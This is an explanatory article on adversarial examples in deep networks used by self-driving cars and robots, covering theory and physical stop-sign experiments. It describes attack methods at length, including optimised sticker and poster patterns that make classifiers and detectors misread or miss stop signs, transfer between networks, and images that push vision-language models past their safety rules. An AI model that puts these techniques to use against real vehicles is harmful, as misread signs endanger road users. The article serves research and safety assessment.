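# Deep neural networks in robots and self-driving vehicles: how absurd recognition errors can cause serious harm

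## The argument and the machines it concerns

A deep neural network is a program made of many layers of weighted sums, with weights learned from examples rather than written by hand. These networks run image search and smart speakers, and engineers now build them into cars and robots. They recognise pictures and speech well, yet they can fail badly on inputs that no person would get wrong. For example, a few stickers on a stop sign have led a network to classify it as a speed limit sign. A long-running safety argument holds that a robot or vehicle inherits these failures from its networks, and that a misread sign or a misheard phrase then causes a dangerous movement.

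The technology journalist Chris Edwards made the argument in January 2019 in *Hidden Messages Fool AI*, a news article in Communications of the ACM. He reported that neural networks were moving into the systems that control robots, and that experimenters could quite easily push the networks into mistakes that "seem ridiculous, but with potentially catastrophic results". The journal Nature covered the same concern that October in a feature titled *Why deep-learning AIs are so easy to fool*.

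### The steps of the argument

Edwards's sentence packs several claims together. Here they are one at a time, each with the kind of evidence that can test it.

1. Networks make errors that people do not make. Experiments on single networks test this, by comparing a network's answer with a person's answer to the same picture or recording.
2. Small changes to an input can trigger such errors. The same experiments test this. Theory tries to explain it, and for some networks a mathematical proof can rule it out up to a given size of change.
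3. Networks of the same kind now steer machines. Engineering descriptions and deployment figures settle this one.
4. The error travels from the network to the machine's movement. Tests on complete vehicles and robots bear on this, and so do investigations of incidents.
5. The movement does harm that nobody can undo. Investigators can establish this for a single crash, and crash statistics show how often it happens.

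The conclusion follows only if all five hold for the same machine. An experiment that fools a network once proves that the error is possible, but finding out how common it is requires counting failures over a great many miles.

Edwards moves quickly from claims about networks to claims about vehicles. The article opens by claiming that, in recent tests, autonomous vehicles could ignore stop signs and smart speakers could turn harmless phrases into malware. The body reports only that a network read a stickered stop sign as a 45 mph sign and that speech systems accepted hidden commands. It describes no vehicle driving past a stop sign, and it mentions malware again only as a kind of software that other networks learn to classify. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), which reports the sticker experiment, tested a road sign classifier, not a self-driving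 car. Misreading a stop sign may well lead a vehicle to ignore it, but that step needs evidence.

The claim about people also needs a qualification. Edwards describes work by Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues, who made subtle changes to images that fooled both humans and networks. Very short exposure seems to matter, because neuroscientists believe that a glimpse of less than a tenth of a second leaves the brain no time to use its feedback circuits, so it behaves more like an artificial network. Nicholas Carlini, then a researcher at Google Brain, told Edwards that these systems don't need to be perfect but should not be "obviously flawed in ways that humans are not". This standard is sensible but demanding, because a machine could make fewer errors than a person overall and still fail to meet it.

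### How a network labels what it sees

A computer stores a photograph as a grid of numbers. Each unit in the network's first layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the products, applies a simple function to the sum and passes the result on. Units in the next layer do the same with those results, and so on up to the last layer. A classifier is a network that assigns one label to an input, such as "stop sign" to a cropped picture. Its last layer produces a score for every label on a fixed list, and the label with the highest score is the output. During training, the program compares the scores with the correct label for each example and shifts the weights a little in the direction that would have reduced the error.

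Nobody tells the network what a stop sign is. It learns whatever patterns in the examples help it to score well, and some of those patterns are coincidences. In *Momentary lapses of reason*, a 2018 feature in New Electronics, the Microsoft researcher Rich Caruana complained that networks fall into "traps that no human would", and gave the example of a network that recognises cows in a grassy field but not cows near water. A network that sorts pictures of pets might likewise favour "cat" whenever a cardboard box is in view, because many people photograph their cats in boxes. Such a network can do well on test pictures that contain the same coincidences and then fail outside the laboratory.

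A high confidence score does not guarantee a right answer. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, reported that small, deliberately chosen changes to the input made several kinds of network give wrong answers with high confidence. A car that slowed down only when its network's confidence was low would not slow down for such an error.

Vehicles have to recognize objects in a whole scene rather than in cropped pictures, so they use detectors, which are networks that find and label objects. Unlike a classifier, a detector can miss an object or report one where there is none. It is also harder to fool on purpose. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, explains in its survey of attacks on machine learning that an attacker has to defeat the detector in many overlapping boxes of different sizes. A successful attack on a classifier is therefore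 weaker evidence that a car can be fooled than it seems.

### From the camera to the brakes

The usual design for a driving system splits the work into stages. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) lists five: sensing, perception, prediction, planning and control. When a car approaches a stop sign, cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) record the scene. Perception turns the recordings into a list of objects, for example a stop sign 40 metres ahead and a van crossing from the left. Prediction estimates where the van will be in a few seconds. Planning picks a path and a speed that bring the car to a stop at the line, and control converts the plan into brake pressure and steering angle.

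If perception puts a 45 mph sign on the list instead, the car can drive into the junction even though prediction, planning and control all work correctly. Kapse gives a similar example, in which a misclassified traffic light leads to a wrong path and possibly a collision. Part of the problem is that a detector typically outputs only a box and a label, leaving out the surrounding scene that might have helped the later stages make a better decision.

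Even a simple classification error can cause a collision. New Electronics describes an early case from the Urban Challenge, a driverless car contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA. MIT's car Talos treated anything below a certain speed as stationary. It cut in front of Cornell's car Skynet, which had almost stopped but still lurched forward now and then, and the two collided at low speed.

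The main reason to doubt that a misread sign must lead to a missed stop is that real vehicles have more than one source of information. Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs driverless taxis, reports in its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that its cars combine cameras, lidar and radar with detailed maps. These sources overlap less for signs than for pedestrians. Waymo credits the cameras with reading signs and traffic light colours, while lidar supplies three-dimensional shape and radar supplies speed. A map can include a permanent stop sign that the camera misreads, but it doesn't help with one that a road crew put up an hour ago. Waymo lists temporary stop signs among the things its onboard computer must handle in real time.

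Waymo also runs a separate layer of software that checks every path the driving network proposes against physical limits and traffic law. How much protection this gives depends on where the checker gets its information. Waymo explains in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) that the checking is possible because its main model outputs objects and road features in an explicit form. If the checker relied on that output alone, it would also miss any stop sign that the model missed. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several supposedly independent safeguards at once. Waymo does not say in either post how much information the two layers share.

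### One network from image to movement

An end-to-end system replaces the separate stages with a single network that takes in sensor data and puts out a steering command or a path. Kapse describes an early example, ALVINN, a road-following network from 1989. It took in a camera image of 30 by 32 points, a laser range image of 8 by 32 points and one feedback value. These inputs fed a middle layer of 29 units, which fed 46 output units that encoded how sharply to turn. If every unit fed every unit in the next layer, ALVINN had about 36,600 weights. Tesla is now pursuing a camera-only, end-to-end system, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026).

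Engineers disagree about which design is safer. According to *Continuous Actions from Discrete Minds* (2026), separate stages let errors accumulate from one to the next and cope poorly with rare situations, whereas a single network can learn the whole task with good driving as its goal. Waymo objects that a network which turns raw pixels into steering commands is a black box whose decisions are hard to understand. Waymo has a commercial interest in this objection because it competes with Tesla, and Axios judged that Waymo's experience gives its view weight but does not settle the debate. Waymo's engineers combine the two designs by training the parts together while keeping the explicit list of objects. Separate stages still dominate robotics as a whole, according to *VIGOR-MPC* (2026).

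A car's design affects what an experiment on road signs can prove about it. A car with separate stages contains a component much like the one in the experiment. An end-to-end network may never label the sign, so results about labels apply only indirectly, and the error to look for is a wrong path. If that error occurs, there is no list of objects that an engineer or a checking program could use to spot it.

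Robots use a closely related system, the vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction directly into robot movements. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) divides it into three parts, which are trained together. The first extracts features from the images. The second, usually a large language model, combines these features with the text of the instruction to determine what the robot should do. The third converts the result into control signals. Errors can come from the instruction as well as the images, because if a speech recogniser transcribes a phrase incorrectly, the robot can receive a clear order to do the wrong thing.

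### With and without a driver

Whether a recognition error affects how the car drives also depends on who is supervising. NHTSA, the US road safety agency, sorts automation into levels from 0 to 5. Levels 0 to 2 are driver assistance, which a human driver must supervise at all times, even when the system steers, brakes and accelerates at the same time. NHTSA sums up these levels for the driver as "You drive, you monitor". At level 3 the system drives, but the driver must be ready to take over on request. At level 4 the system is fully responsible for driving within a limited service area, and at level 5 it is responsible everywhere. Here, an automated driving system means one that does the whole driving task within set limits, with no human supervising from the driver's seat.

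Every vehicle on sale in the United States needs the driver's full attention at all times, according to NHTSA, while driverless cars reach the public as a taxi service. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, reported that Waymo offered public rides in 14 cities in September. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reported 1,528,823 driverless rides in California alone that month, about 51,000 a day. The claim that networks now steer machines was partly a forecast in 2019, but it is a fact in 2026.

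With driver assistance, a person can see the stop sign and brake if they are watching the road. A driverless taxi has to catch its own error quickly, because at 50 km/h a car covers about 14 metres every second.

### Attacks, unfamiliar conditions and ordinary mistakes

An attacker may deliberately cause a network to misread a stop sign. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a network gets it wrong but a person would not. The alteration is called a perturbation. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the network's internal weights, while in a black-box attack, the attacker can at most submit inputs and observe the outputs. Keeping the weights secret gives limited protection because an adversarial example made for one network can also fool another, a property NIST calls transferability. An attacker may also try to make a detector miss a real object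 (a hiding attack) or detect an absent one (an appearing attack).

The same misreading can happen without an attacker. One cause is distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in a network's training examples and those in which it is used. Caruana's cows near water are one example, and a car trained in sunshine and then driven in snow would be another. Even when the conditions match, every network makes some ordinary mistakes, and a small error rate adds up over a fleet. Suppose, for illustration, that a car misread one sign in 100,000 and that each of those 51,000 daily rides passed ten signs. The fleet would then misread about five signs a day.

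A recognition error is just as dangerous to people in the junction whether it is accidental or forced by an attacker, but the two kinds require different evidence. Edwards wrote about forced errors, and NIST expressly leaves accidental flaws such as inaccuracy out of its survey. Tests on ordinary pictures, in turn, tend to miss forced errors. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which brought adversarial examples in deep networks to wide attention, Christian Szegedy and colleagues suggested that such inputs are so improbable that a test set hardly ever contains one, although one lies close to virtually every test picture. By the same reasoning, a fleet could drive millions of miles without meeting anyone who wanted to fool it, and its crash record would be no evidence of how it would perform if someone tried.

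Real attackers may not behave like researchers either. The prominent real-world cases that NIST discusses involve face recognition, phishing pages and malware, not vehicles. In the phishing case, analysts reviewed 4,600 web pages that a commercial detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than calculating perturbations. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It would have to cover crude tampering like this, the calculated attacks in the research literature, snow, and ordinary mistakes.

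## Theory of why small changes flip a network's decision

In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues took photographs that the image classifier AlexNet labelled correctly and searched for the smallest change to each that would make AlexNet label it "ostrich". *Intriguing properties of neural networks* shows a random sample of the results, in which AlexNet labelled every altered picture an ostrich, including one of a yellow school bus. People could hardly see the changes, which averaged about 0.0065 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, or less than two of the 255 steps into which computers usually divide that scale.

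The size of a change matters less than its pattern. The team also added so much random noise to handwritten digits that a person could hardly read them, and a network still labelled 51% of them correctly. When the team instead made a far weaker change calculated for that network, it labelled none correctly.

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" speculates that adversarial examples sit in tiny pockets scattered among ordinary pictures, much as the rational numbers lie among the reals. It also calculates an upper limit on how much each of AlexNet's eight layers can magnify a change, and the eight limits multiply to about 790,000. A high limit doesn't prove that adversarial examples exist, but a low enough one would rule them out.

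### Many small changes that add up

A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues offered a simpler explanation that doesn't require pockets. Suppose a classifier only multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. Someone who knows the weights can raise or lower each value so that every change pushes the score in the same direction. If the picture has *n* values, the weights have an average size *m* and each value changes by *ε*, the score moves by *ε* × *m* × *n*. Because *n* is very large, the score can move a lot even when each change is too small to see.

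A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, three per pixel for red, green and blue. If, for illustration, the weights have an average size of 0.01 and every value changes by one brightness step (1/255) in the direction that lowers the score, the score falls by 150,528 × 0.01 ÷ 255, or about 5.90. A classifier that chooses between two labels commonly turns a score *s* into a confidence of 1/(1 + e^−*s*), so a score of about 2.94 gives 95% confidence. Subtracting 5.90 leaves −2.96, which lowers the confidence to about 5%.

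Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. About half push the score up and half push it down, so the net change typically grows only with the square root of the number of values. That square root is 388 here, so the score moves by about 388 × 0.01 ÷ 255, or 0.015, and the confidence stays close to 95%.

The account is exact for a classifier this simple. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell 3s from 7s, and a calculated change of a quarter of the brightness range to each pixel raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. They then attacked deep networks with a shortcut that treats the network as if it were linear around each picture. With the same size of change, one network got 89.4% of the altered digits wrong, at an average confidence of 97.6%. Their main evidence that the account extends to deep networks is how well this linear shortcut works on them. Small changes also add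 up in audio. Nicholas Carlini told Communications of the ACM that five seconds of audio contain up to 70,000 samples, and that an attacker gains little by changing one but a lot by changing many.

Later tests gave evidence against a strict version of the account. Many networks are linear only within small regions of the space of possible pictures, and their slope changes at the border between regions. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reported that a picture and its adversarial version lie in different regions, and that a path in the attack direction crosses more borders than a path in a random direction. The paper presents this as a refutation of the account's basic assumption. But the slope can change only slightly at a border, so the result is clearer evidence against exact linearity than against the idea that small changes add up.

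### Useful patterns that break easily

Another explanation is that networks learn fragile patterns from their training pictures. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) define a feature as any number calculated from a picture, such as a measure of how furry it looks. A feature is useful if its value tends to go with the correct label, and robust if it stays useful after an attacker has made the worst small change allowed. Ordinary training favours useful features whether or not they are robust, so a network may come to depend on faint patterns that predict the label well but that a tiny change can reverse.

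In their central experiment, they gave each of a set of small photographs in ten classes a new label at random, then altered the photograph slightly so that an ordinary network would also assign the new label. To a person, the resulting training set looked full of mistakes, such as a picture of a dog labelled "cat". They trained a new network on it and tested that network on normal, correctly labelled photographs. It got 63.3% right, compared with 95.3% after normal training and about 10% for guessing. When they instead swapped the labels by a fixed rule, so that the visible content always pointed to the wrong answer, the network still got 43.7% right.

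The new network could hardly have learned this from what people see in the pictures. The alterations must have carried information that also helps classify ordinary photographs, so at least some adversarial examples exploit real regularities rather than random quirks of one network. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical paper on such results, suggests that people may miss these patterns because their eyesight is too coarse or because the patterns spread across the whole image. On that view the network's answer isn't absurd, but a pattern that an invisible change can reverse is still a poor basis for deciding whether to brake.

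Ilyas and colleagues do not claim that fragile features are the only cause, and they cite a researcher who built adversarial examples that don't use them. Gorton and Lewis (2025) propose another cause in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. They assume that a network stores more features than it has units, so the features overlap and activating one slightly activates others. An attacker can slightly change many overlapping features at once, and the small effects add up, just as small pixel changes do in the linear account. In a toy network that squeezed 100 features into 20 units, more overlap made attacks more damaging, and training against attacks reduced the overlap. In a real image classifier, they could test only whether training against attacks reduced overlap, and only indirectly, because nobody can yet set the amount of overlap in a real network.

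### Borders in a space with 150,528 dimensions

Each picture can also be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per pixel value, which a classifier divides into regions, one for each label. When the space has very many dimensions, any region that fills less than half of it can have nearly all its volume close to its border. Mathematicians call this concentration of measure. Several teams have used it to prove that adversarial examples are inevitable, in one case even for a perfect classifier. The proofs assume that the pictures in each class are spread fairly evenly through the space.

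In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) measured pictures of seeds, food and AI-generated scenes. They found that each class occupies a tiny share of the space of possible pictures, and that this share shrinks at least exponentially as the number of dimensions grows. With these measurements, the theorem's minimum probability of an adversarial example falls below zero, so the theorem does not guarantee that adversarial examples exist for these pictures.

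Vulnerability still increased with resolution. The team trained 192 networks on the same pictures at sizes from 64 to 400 pixels a side, and the change per pixel needed to fool them generally shrank as the pictures grew. For one undefended network on the seed pictures, it fell to about a third. The linear formula with a fixed average weight predicts a fall to one thirty-ninth, because the largest pictures have 39 times as many values as the smallest. Each pixel's effective weight presumably shrinks as the number of pixels grows, so the worked example above can't safely be extrapolated to a high-resolution camera.

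Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the design of the networks. Work on untrained networks points towards design. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) is one of a series of papers on adversarial examples in networks with random weights, which have no fragile features learned in training for an attack to exploit.

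In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) measured the number of dimensions in the region of pictures that a network confidently assigns to one class. For a standard classifier, this region had more than 130,000 of the 150,528 possible dimensions, while real photographs of one class varied in only about 20. A region that fills so much of the space passes close to every picture, whatever the picture shows. Across 18 networks, those that resisted attacks better had regions with fewer dimensions. Some of this correlation may come from the method. The team sampled each region by adjusting random noise until the network was confident, and if a network needs only a slight adjustment, the sample will keep the many dimensions of the noise.

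Tanay and Griffin offered a competing geometric account of where the borders go wrong in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016). They argued that a border can tilt in directions in which real pictures hardly vary, until it runs very close to the data. Training on ordinary pictures does little to correct such a tilt.

Another explanation is limited training data. As Salvatore and colleagues recount, Schmidt and colleagues proved in 2018 that, in a simple statistical model, learning to resist attacks takes many more examples than learning to classify. The number needed grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of dimensions. Adding artificial pictures to the training set has worked in practice, which fits this result. The result also implies that a network can score very well on ordinary test pictures long before it has seen enough examples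 to resist attacks.

### Why attacks transfer between networks

An attacker is unlikely to have the weights of the network in a particular car, so it matters in practice whether an attack made for one network also works on another. Whether attacks transfer in this way is also a good test of the theories.

Szegedy and colleagues tested whether changes that fool one network also fool another by training two networks of the same design on separate halves of a set of handwritten digits. Changes calculated for one network raised the other's error rate only from 2.1% to 5.9%. But when the team enlarged the changes by about two-thirds, the second network misclassified 43% of the digits, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same strength.

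If limited data were the whole explanation, networks trained on different examples should make largely different mistakes, and transfer between them should be weak. Only the first of the two figures fits that. The theorems about high-dimensional space don't imply either strong or weak transfer, because they place a border near each picture for any classifier without implying that two classifiers have their borders in the same direction.

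Goodfellow and colleagues argue that attacks transfer from one network to another because networks trained on the same task end up resembling the same linear classifier. Changing an input in the same direction should therefore fool all of them, and they should even agree on the wrong label. When a deep network and a linear classifier both erred on an altered digit, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. Ilyas and colleagues instead attribute transfer to shared fragile features, and they make the more specific prediction that designs better at learning those features should be easier to fool with attacks made for other networks. They trained five designs on the apparently mislabelled pictures, and attacks transferred most often to the designs that learned most from those pictures.

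Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) explain in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* when an attack calculated on one network should fail on another. If two networks give the same output for every input but represent the picture differently inside, any altered picture that fools one must fool the other. But a change to one network's internal values means something different in the other, so there is no particular reason to expect it to do harm there. The team trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. Attacks on the pictures worked almost as well on networks the team had not used to calculate them, while attacks on internal values mostly failed on those networks.

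Attacks should transfer easily among ten nearly identical networks, but a car maker's network may differ a good deal from an attacker's substitute. Two earlier teams also found that pictures designed to make one vision-language model break its safety rules seemed not to transfer to others. Gupta and colleagues suggest that such models handle a picture more like a change to their internal values than like an ordinary input. This could matter for robots because vision-language-action models have a similar structure, but Gupta's team did not test any.

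### Whether people make the same errors

The safety argument is that networks fail where no person would. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested whether people can be fooled too. They blurred the networks' input to imitate the human eye, then calculated changes that fooled ten networks at once. Then 38 people saw pictures for 63 or 71 milliseconds, each followed by a burst of visual noise, and chose between two labels such as "cat" and "dog".

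People made more mistakes on the altered pictures. The alterations might simply have spoiled the image, so the team also showed pictures with the same alteration turned upside down. Of the 35 people who sorted cats from dogs, 22 did worse with the alteration the right way up than upside down. In another test, neither of the answers on offer was correct (the picture might show an aeroplane, for example), and people tended to choose the label the alteration was designed to produce. A later paper by much the same group, which appears to report the same experiment, gives an error rate 4 to 9 percentage points higher than with the upside-down version.

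The team changed pixel values by up to 32 brightness steps, enough for people to notice on the screen, although with unlimited time they generally still recognised the animal. The later paper, *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), lowered that maximum to between 2 and 16 steps and set no time limit. People saw two versions of one picture and chose the one that looked more like, say, a cat. They picked the version that the networks favoured about 3 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. They could do this without mistaking either version for a cat, so the result shows that people and networks share a slight sensitivity to these changes, not that they make the same error.

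Other experiments give conflicting results on how much people and networks have in common. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people can reliably guess which label a machine will give to many kinds of adversarial picture. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that agreement between people and machines was weak, and fell nearly to chance once the experimenters controlled the choice of pictures and possible answers.

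So people are not completely immune, but they mostly are when driving. A driver who first sees a stop sign from 40 metres away at 50 km/h has almost three seconds to look at it, about 45 times as long as Elsayed's participants had.

### How often it happens on a road

Szegedy and colleagues ended their paper by saying they did not know how often adversarial examples occur. None of the later theories gives this frequency either, because they describe the images close to a given image, not which images a camera will record.

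In the worked example, random sensor noise of one brightness step would need to shift the score by almost 200 times its typical amount to bring 95% confidence down to 50%, which will practically never happen. But changing every value by five steps would be enough if 55% of the changes pushed the score the wrong way and 45% pushed it back. Low sun or a dirty lens changes many pixels by far more than five steps, and it changes neighbouring pixels together, so the calculation for random noise doesn't apply. Whether enough of these changes ever push a particular network's score the wrong way depends on its weights and on the light that day. The frequency of deliberate attacks depends on how many people try them, which no theory of networks covers.

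## Experiments on networks that read stop signs

An attacker who can alter a road sign usually can't alter the image file inside a passing car. A camera may not pick up a change of one or two brightness steps per pixel on a printed sign. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Kevin Eykholt, Ivan Evtimov and colleagues therefore looked for changes to the sign itself that would fool the network. The stickered stop sign that Edwards described comes from this study.

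### One pattern for many viewpoints

As a car approaches a sign, the sign grows in the picture, its angle shifts and the light on it may change. A pattern calculated for one picture can fail on the next, so the team searched for a single pattern that would push a classifier towards a chosen wrong label on average over many views of the sign. They used photographs of real signs from different distances and angles, and added artificial changes in brightness and position.

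The calculation also penalised large changes and unprintable colours. It confined the pattern to the surface of the sign, since an attacker can't control the background. For the sticker version, it allowed only patches that people might mistake for graffiti. An average can look good even if the pattern fails from some viewpoints, so the team had to measure how often it failed.

The team carried out a white-box attack on two classifiers it had built itself. According to UC San Diego, the team had found no publicly available classifier for US road signs. The first classifier covered the 17 most common signs in a US collection and labelled 91% of its test pictures correctly. For the second, the team replaced the stop signs in a German collection with American ones and reached 95.7% accuracy. An error rate of 9% on ordinary pictures would be far too high for a car, but the first classifier made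 no mistakes on clean stop signs in the team's tests, and the second recognised 99.4% of 181 photographs of them that the team had taken.

In the laboratory, the team photographed each altered sign from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away (1.5 to 12 metres) and up to 60 degrees to the side. They counted an attack as successful only if the classifier gave the altered sign the chosen wrong label and had read an unaltered sign correctly from the same position. For the road test, they mounted a phone in a car, began filming about 250 feet (76 metres) from the sign and drove towards it at up to 20 mph (32 km/h). They classified every tenth frame, reasoning that a real car would probably skip frames and take a majority vote.

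Black and white stickers made the first classifier label the stop sign "Speed Limit 45" in 100% of the laboratory pictures and 84.8% of the frames from the moving car. A similar set, calculated for the second classifier, produced "Speed Limit 80" from 12 of the 15 laboratory positions (80%) and caused errors in 87.5% of the frames. In both road tests, a majority vote across the frames would have misidentified the stop sign. A full-size poster resembling a faded stop sign caused the first classifier to err every time, both indoors and outdoors, while stickers spelling "LOVE" and "HATE" produced the intended label from only two-thirds of the laboratory positions.

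The two classifiers had different levels of confidence in their wrong labels. The first classifier's confidence in "Speed Limit 45" ranged from 37% to 79%, and from one position it gave that label 37% and "Stop" 31%. A car programmed to slow down whenever confidence was low would have done so for some of these errors. The second classifier mislabeled the sign from 13 of the 15 positions, with confidence above 85% in 10 of those errors, so the same precaution would have helped much less.

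Both classifiers were small, but the method also worked on Inception-v3, a large standard image classifier. It classified a microwave oven with one sticker on it as a "phone" from nine of ten positions.

### The dispute over classifiers and detectors

The team cropped every picture to the sign by hand, so neither classifier had to find the sign. Even so, commentators soon described the result as one about cars. Schneier on Security's *Confusing Self-Driving Cars by Altering Road Signs* (2017) introduced it as a way to confuse "the road sign detection algorithms of self-driving cars".

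Jiajun Lu and colleagues doubted that altered signs would cause problems for self-driving cars even before the sticker study appeared. For *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017), they printed altered pictures of stop signs and photographed them from several distances. Most of the pictures no longer fooled a detector. After the sticker study appeared, Lu, Sibai and colleagues ran two widely used detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on its pictures and videos. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reports that both detectors found every altered sign in the pictures. In the videos, they found altered signs about as well as real ones, although the paper gives no counts.

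Lu and colleagues attribute this to how detectors work. A detector has to draw its own box around the sign, and the box is often off-centre or the wrong size, so the pattern's position within it varies. Careful cropping removes that variation, and resizing every crop to the same dimensions removes much of the effect of distance. The classifiers also used images of only 32 by 32 pixels, in which an attacker may need to change fewer pixels. Each YOLO prediction draws on at least 64 by 64 pixels, and a detector can also use the sign's surroundings.

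Eykholt's team later tested part of this explanation by cropping the pictures at random while keeping most of the sign in view. The stickers then produced the chosen label 70% of the time on the first classifier and 60% on the second. The first classifier still failed to label the sign "Stop" 90% of the time, and the second 100% of the time. Careful cropping had raised the success rate for the chosen label, but the attack also worked without it.

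A simpler reason the detectors coped is that nobody had designed the stickers to fool them. The team had calculated the patterns for two small classifiers, so the reply tested whether they would transfer to very different networks. It couldn't show that a pattern calculated for a detector would also fail. Lu and colleagues claimed only that nobody had yet produced such a pattern.

### Patterns that did fool detectors

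In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) reported that a tiny change could hide a stop sign from the detector Faster R-CNN in a single picture. Hiding the sign throughout a car's approach required a much stronger pattern, and doing so with a printed sign was harder still. They printed three signs, and the detector found the two milder ones about as often as a real sign nearby. It found the most extreme one in 78 of 209 frames, compared with 151 of 205 for the real sign, even though the real sign was smaller. Patterns confined to a small part of the sign mostly failed.

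The group also tried blurring the pictures slightly as a defence, which worked against the tiny changes but not the strong patterns. They suspected that tiny changes work by adding up, as in the linear account, while a network recognises a strong pattern much as it recognises an object.

Eykholt's team had meanwhile calculated stickers for YOLO. In the video that accompanied *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (2017), YOLO detected the sign only when the camera was close. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues reported counts for an attack that hid the sign from the detector with either a poster over the whole sign or two rectangular stickers. The table gives the share of video frames in which the detector found no stop sign. The team had calculated the patterns for YOLO alone, so the Faster R-CNN columns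 measure how well the attack transferred to another detector.

| Alteration | YOLO, indoors | YOLO, outdoors | Faster R-CNN, indoors | Faster R-CNN, outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poster | 85.6% | 72.5% | 85.9% | 40.2% |
| Stickers | 85.0% | 63.5% | 58.9% | 18.9% |

The last column applies to an attacker who doesn't know which detector a car uses. The same team also tested an appearing attack by putting several printed stickers on an office wall and a cupboard. YOLO reported stop signs in 25% to 79% of the frames, depending on the video.

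Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018), in *ShapeShifter*, ran the most convincing drive-by test, because they put a real stop sign next to each altered one. They recoloured the red area of three printed signs, left the white lettering alone, and drove towards each pair from about 200 feet (61 metres) at 5 to 15 mph. Faster R-CNN found the real sign in every frame. It recognised the first altered sign as a stop sign in one frame out of 405, and never recognised the other two, in 445 and 367 frames. However, the patterns were conspicuous and transferred poorly to other detectors. Six other detectors found one of the three signs in all 15 of the team's indoor photographs.

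In *Seeing isn't Believing*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2018) fooled detectors at greater distances and with smaller alterations than earlier studies had. They covered 20% to 25% of a real stop sign with stickers and filmed it outdoors from up to 25 metres. The stickers hid the sign from YOLO in 89% of frames on average between 20 and 25 metres, and in 70% between 10 and 15 metres. The attacks also transferred better between detectors than those in the earlier studies. Stickers calculated for Faster R-CNN fooled four other detectors in 58% to 78% of outdoor frames. For an appearing attack, the team printed a 60 cm poster, which YOLO took for a stop sign in over 98% of frames at 5 to 10 metres on a cloudy day.

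Lu's early doubts therefore hold for the original stickers but not for detectors in general. Fooling a detector took stronger patterns, usually calculated with full knowledge of its weights. On a different detector, these patterns succeeded in anywhere from almost no frames to more than three-quarters of them.

### From video frames to a moving car

These percentages count every frame equally, but a car needs to recognise the sign while it can still stop. Zhao and colleagues put the braking distance from 60 km/h on a dry road at about 20 metres, and warned that recognising a sign from 10 metres can be too late. Eykholt and colleagues began filming their detector tests only 30 feet (9 metres) away, which a car at 50 km/h covers in about two-thirds of a second, so their figures don't show whether YOLO would have found the sign earlier. Chen's and Zhao's teams did test at the distances where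 a car has to start braking.

A car's software also tracks objects from one frame to the next. Outdoors, YOLO detected the stickered sign in 84 of 230 frames. Eykholt and colleagues expected cars to require detection in a majority of frames, and a car with that rule would ignore the sign. A car might stop if its software retained any sign after a few clear detections. But that rule would make appearing attacks easier, because a few frames of a false stop sign would be enough to trigger the brakes.

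Other parts of the car might also compensate for the error. A map may already list the stop sign, and the planner may slow down for crossing traffic with or without a sign, or reject a 45 mph limit on a narrow street. None of these experiments included a map, a second type of sensor or a planner. The detectors were general-purpose, trained on 80 kinds of everyday object, and Chen and colleagues acknowledged that safety-critical systems probably don't use such detectors.

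Eykholt's team described the consequences differently for different readers. In a Robohub blog post, *Physical adversarial examples against deep neural networks*, the team warned that a real autonomous vehicle "would not see the STOP", possibly leading to a crash. In their paper on detectors, they called it an open question whether the attack could defeat a complete control system. The experiments support the paper's more cautious wording, and answering its question took tests on production cars.

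### Why not just cover the sign?

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, objected that the stop sign attack makes little sense as a crime. Someone who wants self-driving cars to crash at a junction can put a bag over the sign or knock it down. This takes no knowledge of machine learning, and it works in any light, from any angle and against any network. A calculated pattern may not work on the network in the car, and it takes expertise and effort. The *ShapeShifter* researchers reported in *Talk Proposal* (2019) that they often had to go back and forth between designing, printing and testing their signs.

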